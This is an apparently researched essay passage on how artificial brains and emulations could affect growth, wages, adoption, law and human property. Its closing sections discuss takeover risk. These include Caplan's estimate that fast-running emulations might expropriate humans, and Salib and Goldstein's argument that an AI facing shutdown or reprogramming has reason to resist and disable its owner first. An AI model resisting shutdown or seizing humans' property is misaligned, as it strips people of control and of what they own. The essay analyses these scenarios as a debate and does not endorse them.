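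Current AI falls on both sides of this line. In his February 2026 slides, Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. A radiologist with AI is therefore quite like a farmer with a tractor. A driverless taxi does the driver's whole job, and Jones expects wages to fall in jobs like that. With artificial brains, most office jobs would be like the driver's.

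Engines helped to make more engines. Lorries carried steel to car factories, and tractors freed farm workers to take jobs there. But the factories still needed people, so a car maker that reinvested all its profits would eventually have run short of workers. A factory staffed by artificial brains and robots would not have that limit, though it could still run short of electricity or metals.

Emulated or artificial brains could also do research, which engines can't. This difference matters only if more researchers would produce many more useful ideas, which is much less certain than the effect of such brains on the supply of labour.

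Artificial brains could also spread new skills faster. When one lorry driver learns a difficult route, the others still have to learn it themselves. A firm could train one artificial driver and copy it to all its lorries overnight. Employers of farm workers in the 1950s could not copy skills this way, and people who left farming often had to learn a new trade from scratch.

An artificial brain resembles the internal combustion engine in how much it depends on other things, and differs mainly in relieving the shortage of workers. If other shortages are severe enough, this difference might not matter much for growth, and the engine would be a good guide to how much growth to expect. The difference would still matter for wages, because people would compete with the new machine instead of operating it.

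### Could people go the way of horses?

In 1983 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, as horses had after the tractor arrived. Brynjolfsson and McAfee took up the comparison in a 2015 article in Foreign Affairs.

For most of the 19th century, new technology increased the number of horses. The US population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced them on long journeys. Railways carried far more goods and passengers than before, and horses had to take them to and from the station. The internal combustion engine then took over the short journeys and the ploughing as well, which left most horses without work. Hanson's model of human wages has a similar turning point.

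A farmer would keep a working horse only if its work was worth more than its feed, which took more than three acres of crops to grow. Once a tractor could do the work for less, farmers stopped replacing their horses. Competition with machines could likewise push people's wages below the cost of food and housing. Wages fall that far in some of the models discussed earlier, but not in others.

The tractor also displaced people, but they did much better than the horses. Over eight million workers left farms for other jobs, mostly in factories and services. The change was slow and painful for many of them, and Steckel and White note that farm wages stayed well below other wages for years because people didn't leave fast enough. But unlike the horses, the workers could move into jobs that no tractor could do. Whether people facing artificial brains would fare more like the farm workers or the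 horses depends mainly on whether there are still jobs that artificial brains can't do.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. Horses belonged to farmers, who kept the savings when they switched to tractors. People who own shares, land or machines would gain from the switch to artificial brains. Caplan's review for Econlib (2016) quotes a passage of Hanson's book in which most humans live far from the cities where emulations work, in "a comfortable retirement" paid for by their investments. Hanson calls these people marginalised, which Caplan finds a bizarre word for them.

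A comfortable retirement requires something to invest. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's private wealth, and many people elsewhere own even less. For them, property is a weak answer to the horse argument unless governments share out some of the gains. Voters could demand that, and Jones expects the gains to be large enough that everyone could end up better off. He describes sharing them as a question of politics rather than economics. The economics supports him on one point, since a larger economy could provide for the same number of people with a smaller share of its output.

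People also choose what the economy produces. When farmers stopped feeding horses, the land they saved was a pure gain because nobody had grown crops for the horses' benefit. Most of the economy, by contrast, exists to feed, house and entertain people. Some customers will also want other people to provide what they buy. Jones points out that chess has never been more popular, even though a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen, and says he would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than watch robots.

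It is unclear how many people could earn a living from such preferences. Millions of people watch chess online, but few players make a living from tournaments. Care and teaching employ far more people, and many parents would probably pay extra for a human nursery teacher. Fewer customers would pay extra for a human to process an insurance claim.

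## How fast firms adopt machines that think, and what the statistics show

Insurers would have to buy an artificial brain, trust it with claims and adapt their procedures to it before it could replace their clerks. Slow adoption was the most common reason surveyed economists gave for expecting modest growth. Their classic example is the electric motor, which took about 40 years to have a clear effect on productivity. Today's AI is a partial test of whether machines that think will spread faster. More than a billion people use it, but its effect on output is still too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

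### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

In the 1980s, American offices were full of computers but productivity growth was slow. The economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Power companies opened central stations in New York and London in the early 1880s. But according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900, and they did not pass half or noticeably raise productivity until the 1920s.

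In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, in buildings strong enough to support the shafts. When electricity came, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Others used one motor for each group of machines. Both changes saved some energy but left the building and the flow of work much as before.

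The large gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could rearrange its equipment without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, also concluded that getting more output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than saving energy.

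Owners of steam plants often had a good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose an old steam plant costs $80 per unit of output to run, and a new electric plant costs $60 to run plus $30 for the building and machines. A new steam plant would need the same $30, so anyone starting from nothing would choose electricity. But the owner of the old plant has already paid for it, so replacing it would raise the cost per unit from $80 to $90. David thought this was the main reason for the delay. Engineers and architects also had to work out the new layout for many kinds of factory, and electricity was expensive until regional utilities built large power stations.

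The gains from electrification were large when they finally came. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few unusual successes can't explain the increase.

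David and Wright think the surge came from electricity combined with a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose 50–70% faster than prices in about a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully.

The 1920s are good evidence that a technology can look disappointing for decades before its benefits appear, but not that those benefits will include explosive growth. Productivity in the whole private economy rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

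### Investment that official figures miss

Part of the delay might be a measurement error. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a computer as investment, but when staff spend months redesigning their work to suit it, the accounts mostly show their wages with no matching output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in a technology's early years and overstate it later, when the redesigned work pays off. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

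Suppose a firm has 100 workers who together produce $10 million a year. For three years, five of them redesign the firm's procedures, and measured output drops to $9.5 million. In the fourth year all 100 return to ordinary work, and the better procedures let them produce $11 million. Measured productivity falls by 5% and later rises by 16%. If the redesign had been counted as output and valued at its cost, measured productivity would have stayed level for three years and then risen by 10%.

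For a whole economy, let u be unmeasured investment as a share of measured output, and Δu its change over a year. Then, roughly,

$$\text{true growth} = \text{measured growth} + \frac{\Delta u}{1+u}$$

If u rises from 2% to 5% over three years, official figures understate growth by about one percentage point a year. If u then stays at 5%, measured growth is correct again, but measured output is still too low. The error in growth is therefore largest when firms are rapidly increasing their efforts to reorganise, as many may be doing now.

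For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, official figures would have understated growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which is more than Cowen expects AI to add.

This theory is hard to test because a useless technology would also take up a lot of firms' time and produce nothing at first. Share prices may help to distinguish a useless technology from one whose benefits come later. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that technology companies with more advanced use of AI tend to have a higher market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets. We would expect this either if they had built up valuable know-how that the accounts leave out or if investors were too excited about AI.

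### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The most influential recent argument for slow adoption comes from two computer scientists at Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate several stages:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns those methods into products that people can use.
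- *Adoption* is the decision by a person or firm to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the slower process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it.

Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. If the four stages took 2, 3, 5 and 20 years in sequence, making the first, invention, instantaneous would cut the total only from 30 years to 28.

The stages also depend on one another, because developers learn from how products perform in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, repeats the essay's comparison of the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because their developers have had to test each improvement on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis did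 well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI often speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck. In law, for example, both sides can use AI to write more documents without settling disputes any better. They also point out that American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the problems this causes are now obvious. An artificial brain could design a replacement, but it couldn't make the agencies involved agree to install it.

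AI's effects could be large even if firms adopt it slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI's impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, far more than Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of growth.

The essay is less useful as a forecast for artificial brains, because it describes a future in which people supervise AI and controlling it becomes a growing share of their work. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. That is slightly overstated, because someone could expect such machines and still think that drug trials will take years. But it identifies an important assumption. Narayanan himself says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

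### Hiring an artificial brain

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an artificial brain might redesign an office. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman suggests that advocates of fast change would reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in two ways. The first reply is that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. The second is that firms or countries that adopted AI quickly might outcompete the cautious ones.

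The first reply is strong for work that people already do remotely. A remote accountant starts a job with a laptop, some passwords and a few weeks of instruction. An artificial brain could start the same way, reading the same documents and asking colleagues the same questions. American employers hire more than 60 million people in a typical year, mostly to replace people who have left, so they have plenty of practice at bringing newcomers into existing jobs.

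The owner of a steam plant had already paid for the building, whereas an employer pays wages every month, so switching saves money almost immediately if a machine worker, including its chips and electricity, costs less than the wage. Notice periods and redundancy pay add to the cost of switching, but usually much less than a new factory would.

An artificial brain would still need time to learn a job, because much of what experienced staff know is not written down, and Newman notes that much other valuable knowledge is a trade secret. If a person needs six months to learn a job, an artificial brain that thinks five times as fast might still need most of that time, because customers and colleagues would answer its questions at their usual speed. But a firm would have to train only one artificial brain, which it could then copy.

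A lack of good advice is rarely the only thing that stops a firm from reorganising. Large companies can already hire excellent consultants, yet their reorganisations still take years, partly because managers resist plans that would abolish their own jobs. This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore more convincing about replacing individual workers than about transforming whole organisations.

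New firms could avoid this problem by starting without the old jobs. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites research showing that start-ups built around AI are already smaller and flatter than comparable firms. Suppose such firms have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles every year. They would have half the market in less than seven years, or in about 20 if the ratio doubled only every three years. The faster rate seems plausible for software or bookkeeping, but much less so for airlines, which need aircraft and landing slots, or hospitals, which need buildings and licences.

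Today's AI is not yet a good test of any of this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers leading AI agents produced in an open-ended trial. A firm that uses such an agent still needs a person to check its work, so it can't rely on the agent as it would on an experienced employee.

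### Licences, liability and safety tests

More than a fifth of American workers need a government licence for their job, including doctors, lawyers, electricians and most schoolteachers. If the law still required a human in these jobs, better machines would not help much. Suppose jobs that earn a quarter of all income were closed to machines, and machines did everything else at no cost. By Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, output would rise fourfold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but only about 1.8-fold if it is 0.3. Displaced workers could raise these limits by moving into the protected jobs, if they could get licences.

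Liability can stop firms from using machines even where the law permits them. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital $50 on every scan but misses one more cancer in every 10,000 scans than a radiologist would. If each missed cancer leads to $1 million in damages, the expected damages are $100 a scan, so the hospital would lose money by using the system. Liability works well here because it makes the hospital take account of real harm, but it works badly if courts punish a machine's mistakes more severely than the same mistakes by a person.

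Safety tests can be slow because serious failures are rare. If a machine completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe would take about 250 million miles without a death. If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars would need 50 years, while 10,000 cars would need six months. Regulators who allow only a small trial may therefore never see enough evidence to allow a large one. Copies of an artificial brain would let testers gather evidence quickly, but all the copies would share any hidden fault.

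Clinical trials are slow partly because of regulation. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, and they criticise people who want to keep every existing rule. Their examples of excessive caution are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Planning rules affect the supply of machines as well as their use. Data centres need power stations and grid connections, and American power projects completed in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. Officials might still have to hold a public hearing even if an artificial brain could fill in the forms in seconds.

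### Competition between countries

Hanson and Davidson both argue that one country removing the obstacles would be enough to start fast growth. Other governments would then have to relax their rules or fall behind. The pressure on them depends heavily on how much faster the permissive country grows. In the table, a cautious country is assumed to keep growing at 2% a year.

| Growth in the permissive country | How much larger its economy becomes, relative to the cautious one, in ten years |
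|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 2.1 times as large |
| 30% | 11 times as large |

A government could easily tolerate the first outcome to keep rules that voters like. European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops, for example, although American farmers have used them since 1996 and now plant them on over 90% of their maize and soya fields. The European Union has accepted somewhat less productive farming and kept its rules despite competition.

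The last outcome would be very hard to tolerate, because an economy 11 times as large could also pay for a far larger army. Competition should therefore lead countries to abandon strict rules if the effects of artificial brains are enormous, but not if they are modest. So regulation is a fairly good reason to expect a delay, but a weak reason to rule out very fast growth.

Britain's early rules for motor vehicles show how long a delay can last. A law of 1865 limited them to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk in front. Parliament relaxed it in 1896, ten years after Benz patented his car, and by then French and German manufacturers were well ahead. The car spread slowly enough for British firms to catch up, and in the 1930s they made more cars than French firms did. A country that waited ten years while its rival's economy grew by 30% a year might not be able to catch up.

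Competition could fail in other ways. The main powers might agree on common limits, or the countries that make advanced chips might refuse to sell them to a reckless country. Governments also will not feel pressure to copy the permissive country until they see it doing better, which could take years. In the earlier example of machine workers that pay for more machines, output growth did not pass 10% until the sixth year.

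### How much people use AI

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people alive. Stanford's AI Index found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, according to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in around five.

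More demanding measures give much lower numbers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* scores large American companies on how far they have actually adopted AI. The score has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Technology companies have adopted AI very rapidly, while others have been slower but are accelerating.

The time people spend using AI probably matters most for output. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which corresponds to people being 25% more productive while using AI. At that rate, using AI for 30% of work hours would raise productivity by 7.5%, which would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years.

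Narayanan and Kapoor use similar evidence in their guide to argue that AI is not spreading unusually fast. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The guide also noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million, which suggested growth was slowing. That evidence now looks weaker because OpenAI has since gained another billion users. The distinction between having access to AI and using it for important work still seems right.

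Revenue is a useful check on how much firms use AI, since they rarely pay large sums for something they hardly use. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, about 0.2% of US output. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, so the benefit could be several times larger than revenue and still be hard to see in national statistics.

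AI's effect on the economy could become visible in the statistics quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from one quarter to the next, after growing by about 144% the quarter before. If it kept growing at 47% a quarter for three years, its annual revenue would reach nearly $7 trillion, more than a fifth of current US output. That is very unlikely, since growth had already slowed. But for the modest forecasts to be right, revenue growth has to slow a lot within a few years.

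### Jobs, productivity and data centres

AI has not caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

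The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may stop hiring because of AI, which doesn't count as a layoff. Goldman estimates that employment in construction related to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs attributed to AI. Some of AI's early effect on employment may therefore be temporary construction work.

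Productivity has grown fairly quickly. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest rise since 2020, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the Bureau's first estimate was only 3.6%. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to that quarter. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

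Productivity has grown faster since 2019, leaving output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier pace. AI might have caused some of the gain, but the period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth in the most recent year, when people used AI most, was only slightly above the average since 2019.

In the same release, workers received 52.7% of business output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Models of machine workers predict a falling share, but it had been declining for years before generative AI existed. Productivity rose 5.0% over the year at non-financial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. We would expect roughly this gap if AI helps with office work and does little for physical work, but the gap is weak evidence because manufacturing productivity has hardly grown since 2007.

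Spending on data centres makes the growth figures harder to interpret. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of GDP. This category includes a lot besides data centres, and the calculation does not subtract imported chips. Furman also thought that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of the lost growth by raising growth in other sectors.

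Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it turns out to be useful, but it adds to growth only while construction keeps increasing. If spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, and 60% of the extra spending goes on imports, GDP growth is 0.4 percentage points higher that year. If spending stays at 2% the following year, the contribution to growth falls to zero. An investment boom could therefore look for several years as if AI were starting to raise growth, and the end of the boom would lower growth even if AI were steadily making firms more productive.

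### What each forecast would have predicted by now

Most of the forecasts imply fairly similar statistics for late 2026, because the most dramatic ones concern machines that do not exist yet.

| Forecast | What it implies for the US by late 2026 | What would count strongly against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Output about 0.3% higher after four years | A clear and lasting rise in productivity growth |
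| Cowen | Output up to 2% higher after four years | Several years of growth far above 2.5% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many users, few reorganised firms | Ordinary firms handing over most of their work within a few years |
| Moll and Imas | Perhaps the start of a rise towards 4–5% growth | Growth above 10% by the late 2030s |
| Amodei and Aschenbrenner | Rapidly improving AI, with most of the extra growth still to come | Growth near 2% long after cheap AI can do most jobs |
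| Hanson | Little effect from today's AI | A large effect from today's AI within a decade or so |

Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". That has held up well so far for employment and output. Of the forecasts in the table, theirs probably best fits the combination of huge use and small measured effects. But someone who expects an explosion in the 2030s would also have expected a fairly ordinary 2026.

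The differences between the modest forecasts are too small to measure. If productivity growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of v, the number of years needed to detect a lasting rise of d is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2v}{d}\right)^2$$

With v at 1.2 percentage points, Cowen's half-point rise would take about 23 years to detect, and Acemoglu's 0.07-point rise would take more than a thousand. A three-point rise would be detectable within a year. A single revision to the official data can be about four times as large as Acemoglu's effect. The Bureau first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that productivity had grown 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and raised this to 2.4% within weeks.

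The current figures show that today's AI is not causing explosive growth. Almost nobody claimed that it would, so this should hardly change anyone's view about artificial brains.

Company accounts may give an earlier warning of explosive growth than GDP. In the models with explosive growth, machine workers earn enough to pay for more machine workers. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so its revenue that quarter left nothing to pay for expansion. If AI companies began to finance most of their new chips and power stations from what their machines earned, and the work those machines did doubled every year, that would be much better evidence for the forecasts of fast growth than another billion users.

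## Law, ownership and the place of humans

If machines earn enough to pay for more machines, then under today's law the earnings go to the machines' owners. Legislators could change this, and the case for doing so would be strongest for emulations, which would remember being people and might be conscious. The law would affect how fast the workforce grows and who gains from it, but better chips or scanners would not settle what the law should be.

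### Could anyone own an emulation?

Today's courts would probably treat an emulation as property. *The Future of Machines* (Low, Wan and Wu, 2022) explains that people often see property and personhood as opposites, and that machines currently count as property. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), a JURIST commentary by two legal scholars, explores the consequences through the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company scans dying people. The scanned people can't sign contracts or earn money, the company owns whatever they create, and the relative who pays for the account can have them deleted. The commentary argues that present copyright and contract law could produce much the same servitude. A dying customer would have accepted the company's terms before the scan, and the emulation would have no legal remedy if the company broke them.

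Legal systems already recognise many persons that aren't human, including corporations, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) concludes that most countries could give AI legal personality, but none has to and all should refrain for now. One reason to grant it is convenience, since accident victims would have somebody to sue. Chesterman finds this weak, because a manufacturer could escape liability by leaving victims to sue a machine that owns nothing. The other reason is that the machine deserves protection for its own sake.

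That second reason is much stronger for an emulation than for a chatbot. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. But *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one might not be the same person as the original. Doubt about identity matters for inheritance and marriage. It matters much less for whether it would be acceptable to "murder" an emulation by deleting its file, a question an imagined critic asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), because deleting the only copy of a conscious emulation kills somebody, whether or not that is the original person.

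Some American states are moving towards denying AI legal personhood. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI or any inanimate object, and defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens. Tennessee excluded software and "any type of machine" from its definition of a person in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that is not yet law, covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which would clearly include an emulation. Under the bill, an emulation could not own property or marry, and any assets associated with it would belong to the person responsible for running it.

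The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, and criticizes them for having neither an expiry date nor a procedure for scientific review. The count is slightly too high, because North Dakota's law only defines the word "person", as Liebman notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). A Kentucky legislator has since announced a similar bill, in September, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, as James reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Nobody seems to have drafted these laws with emulations in mind, and later legislatures can repeal them, so they are weak evidence of what the law will be in 2050. But they suggest that the first emulations would start out as property in at least some places.

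### What rights would do to the supply of workers

In the earlier example of self-financing machines, a worker costs $50,000 and earns $100,000 a year, and its owner spends half of those earnings on more workers. Legal rights could greatly slow the resulting growth.

| Legal rule | Growth in the number of workers in the first year |
|---|---|
| The owner keeps all the earnings | 100% |
| The creator must first deposit $100,000 for the worker's retirement | 33% |
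| The worker keeps 80% of the earnings and spends it all | 20% |
| The law limits new copies to 3% of the existing number | 3% |

The third row depends on how the workers spend their money. If free emulations also spent half of their earnings on making copies of themselves, their number would double every year, as it does when they have owners. Hanson's argument that wages fall to roughly the cost of running a copy requires only enough emulations willing to make copies that work for that wage, so it doesn't depend on slavery. Personhood would therefore shrink the supply of cheap workers mainly if it came with limits on copying or a duty to support the copies.

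Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would restrict births or require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering a ban on simulating any living person without their consent, which would also protect skilled workers from employers who wanted to copy them secretly.

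A right not to be deleted could be expensive too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds and use their hardware for newer ones. Suppose an employer replaces a worker with a better version every year and has to keep the old versions running at full speed. In the tenth year, it would be paying to run nine retired minds for each working one. If it were allowed to pause them, it would pay only for storage, but a court would then have to decide how an endless pause differs from death.

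The usual view is that treating emulations as property is better for the economy but morally worse. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an essay by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, disputes the economic claim. They argue that AI systems with their own goals would work and invent less if they couldn't keep any of the proceeds. An owner might also assign them to the wrong work, such as by refusing to let a brilliant AI researcher work for a competitor. They cite research finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%. They suggest that developers would still have a reason to build AI if they received a share of its earnings.

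The argument about effort probably applies better to emulations, which would have human motives, than to AI whose motives designers can shape. The essay's argument about growth has a bigger problem. It imagines that free AIs end up consuming half of all resources, and says faster growth would eventually make up for this. But an 18% rise in GDP is a one-time gain. If humans gave up half of an economy that was 18% larger, they would have 59% of what they had before. Only a lasting increase in the growth rate could make up for that loss, and it might take a long time. If the economy grew at 3% a year instead of 2%, output would take 71 years to reach twice what it would otherwise have been.

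### Living on investments

In Hanson's scenario, humans retire on what they already own, including land, shares and patents, while most ems earn little more than the cost of running them. Hanson thinks the ems' lives could still be decent, with no hunger or disease, excellent entertainment and an indefinite retirement. He adds that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. In his review on Bet On It, Caplan replied that no middle-class parent would find this comforting if it described their child's future.

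How well a human fared would depend heavily on what they owned. Suppose average output per person starts at $80,000 and two people each earn $50,000 a year, but one of them also has $200,000 in shares that pay 5%. Artificial brains then make the economy ten times as large and cut the human wage to $5,000, while the shares keep pace with the economy. The last column adds a 10% tax on all income, which the government divides equally among humans.

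| | Income before | Income after | Income after, with the tax and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and shares | $60,000 | $105,000 | $174,500 |
| Wages only | $50,000 | $5,000 | $84,500 |

Without the tax, the shareholder's income goes from 1.2 times the other person's to 21 times. With the tax, even the person who owns nothing is much better off than before. *Chace on Age of Em* quotes the reviewer Chace, who thinks a happy retirement for everyone is achievable but not a "slam dunk". That seems about right, or slightly optimistic for countries that can't tax the machines and whose citizens own few of them.

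The assumption that shares keep pace with the economy is also optimistic. Shares in a company that employs people to do office work might become worthless. Very fast growth comes from reinvesting profits, so someone who spent all their returns would fall behind. If the economy and investments both doubled every month, $1,000 invested at the start of a year would be worth about $4 million by the end, while $1,000 invested six months later would be worth $64,000.

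These payments also depend on the legal status of emulations. If there were ten emulations for every human and all of them qualified, the payment would fall from $80,000 to about $7,300. If an emulation cost $5,000 a year to run, the payment would more than cover its costs even if it did no work, so people would have a reason to make more copies until the payment fell to about $5,000. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think societies would need to restrict copying, treat humans more generously, or both.

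If emulations could vote and outnumbered humans ten to one, they could rewrite the laws on tax and property. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them. They also describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy grew a million-fold, the human share would be 100 times today's output. But if output grew only 8,000-fold before reaching the limit set by sunlight, 0.01% would be about 80% of today's output, so humans would need a larger share.

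### Would ems take what humans own?

Caplan's most serious objection is that the ems might not let humans keep their property. Ems would think so fast that they would live through thousands of years in one human year. In the review, Caplan argued that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the risk over a human year would be around 40%. The formula is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

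where p is the risk in each generation and n is the number of generations. With p at 0.005 and n at 100, P is 39.4%, so his arithmetic is right. A hundred generations of 25 years would take 2,500 years of em experience.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk in one human year |
|---|---|
| 100 generations at 0.5% each | 39% |
| 40 generations at 0.5% each | 18% |
| 100 generations, with the risk rising steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% | 63% |
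| A 10% chance that ems are hostile, with a 5% risk in each of 100 generations, and otherwise no risk | 10% |
| Emulations that run at five times human speed, at 0.5% per 25 years of experience | 0.1% |

Caplan's calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, so a long peace would be no evidence that the next generation was safe. In the fourth row, the first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but most of it comes from uncertainty about what ems are like. If they turn out to be peaceful, they stay peaceful, so the total risk is far lower. In his short assessment on Bet On It, however, Caplan says the risk would probably rise as ems developed their own identity and social ties while humans contributed nothing to the economy.

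His starting figure of 0.5% also looks low. It implies one expropriation in about 5,000 years, whereas landowners in Russia and China lost their land during the 20th century. But the last row shows that the danger depends on how fast emulations run. Those described in the estimates of running costs could run at about five times human speed, which would give humans decades to notice a problem and respond.

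Hanson argued that ems would hesitate to rob humans because both would rely on the same legal and financial systems, and because retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. He compared this to workers today, who don't kill retirees and take their savings. He called a human retirement in the em economy "a reasonable hope". In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he said that this was quite different from telling people not to worry, and that he could offer few guarantees, especially about what would happen after the age of em, which might last a year or two.

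In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answered that guarantees weren't the issue. He said his argument implied that ems would probably wipe out humans within a year, and asked Hanson what was wrong with it. This overstates Caplan's own result, since 39% is less than even odds and losing property isn't the same as dying. But Hanson's reply mostly clarifies how little he had promised, without giving a lower estimate or disputing any step of the calculation.

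*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a more detailed version of Hanson's hope. Under present law, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI that has different goals from the company's. A capable AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. The company's promise not to switch the AI off wouldn't be credible. Giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm would let both sides gain from many small trades, and they would lose those gains if they went to war.

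This argument is good as long as humans have something that AI wants to buy. In Hanson's scenario, humans mainly have property. If they owned 90% of all wealth, ems could become ten times as rich by taking it and would lose little trade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that giving digital people some rights could make a takeover easier, because they would have more legitimate power.

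### Would employers copy only docile people?

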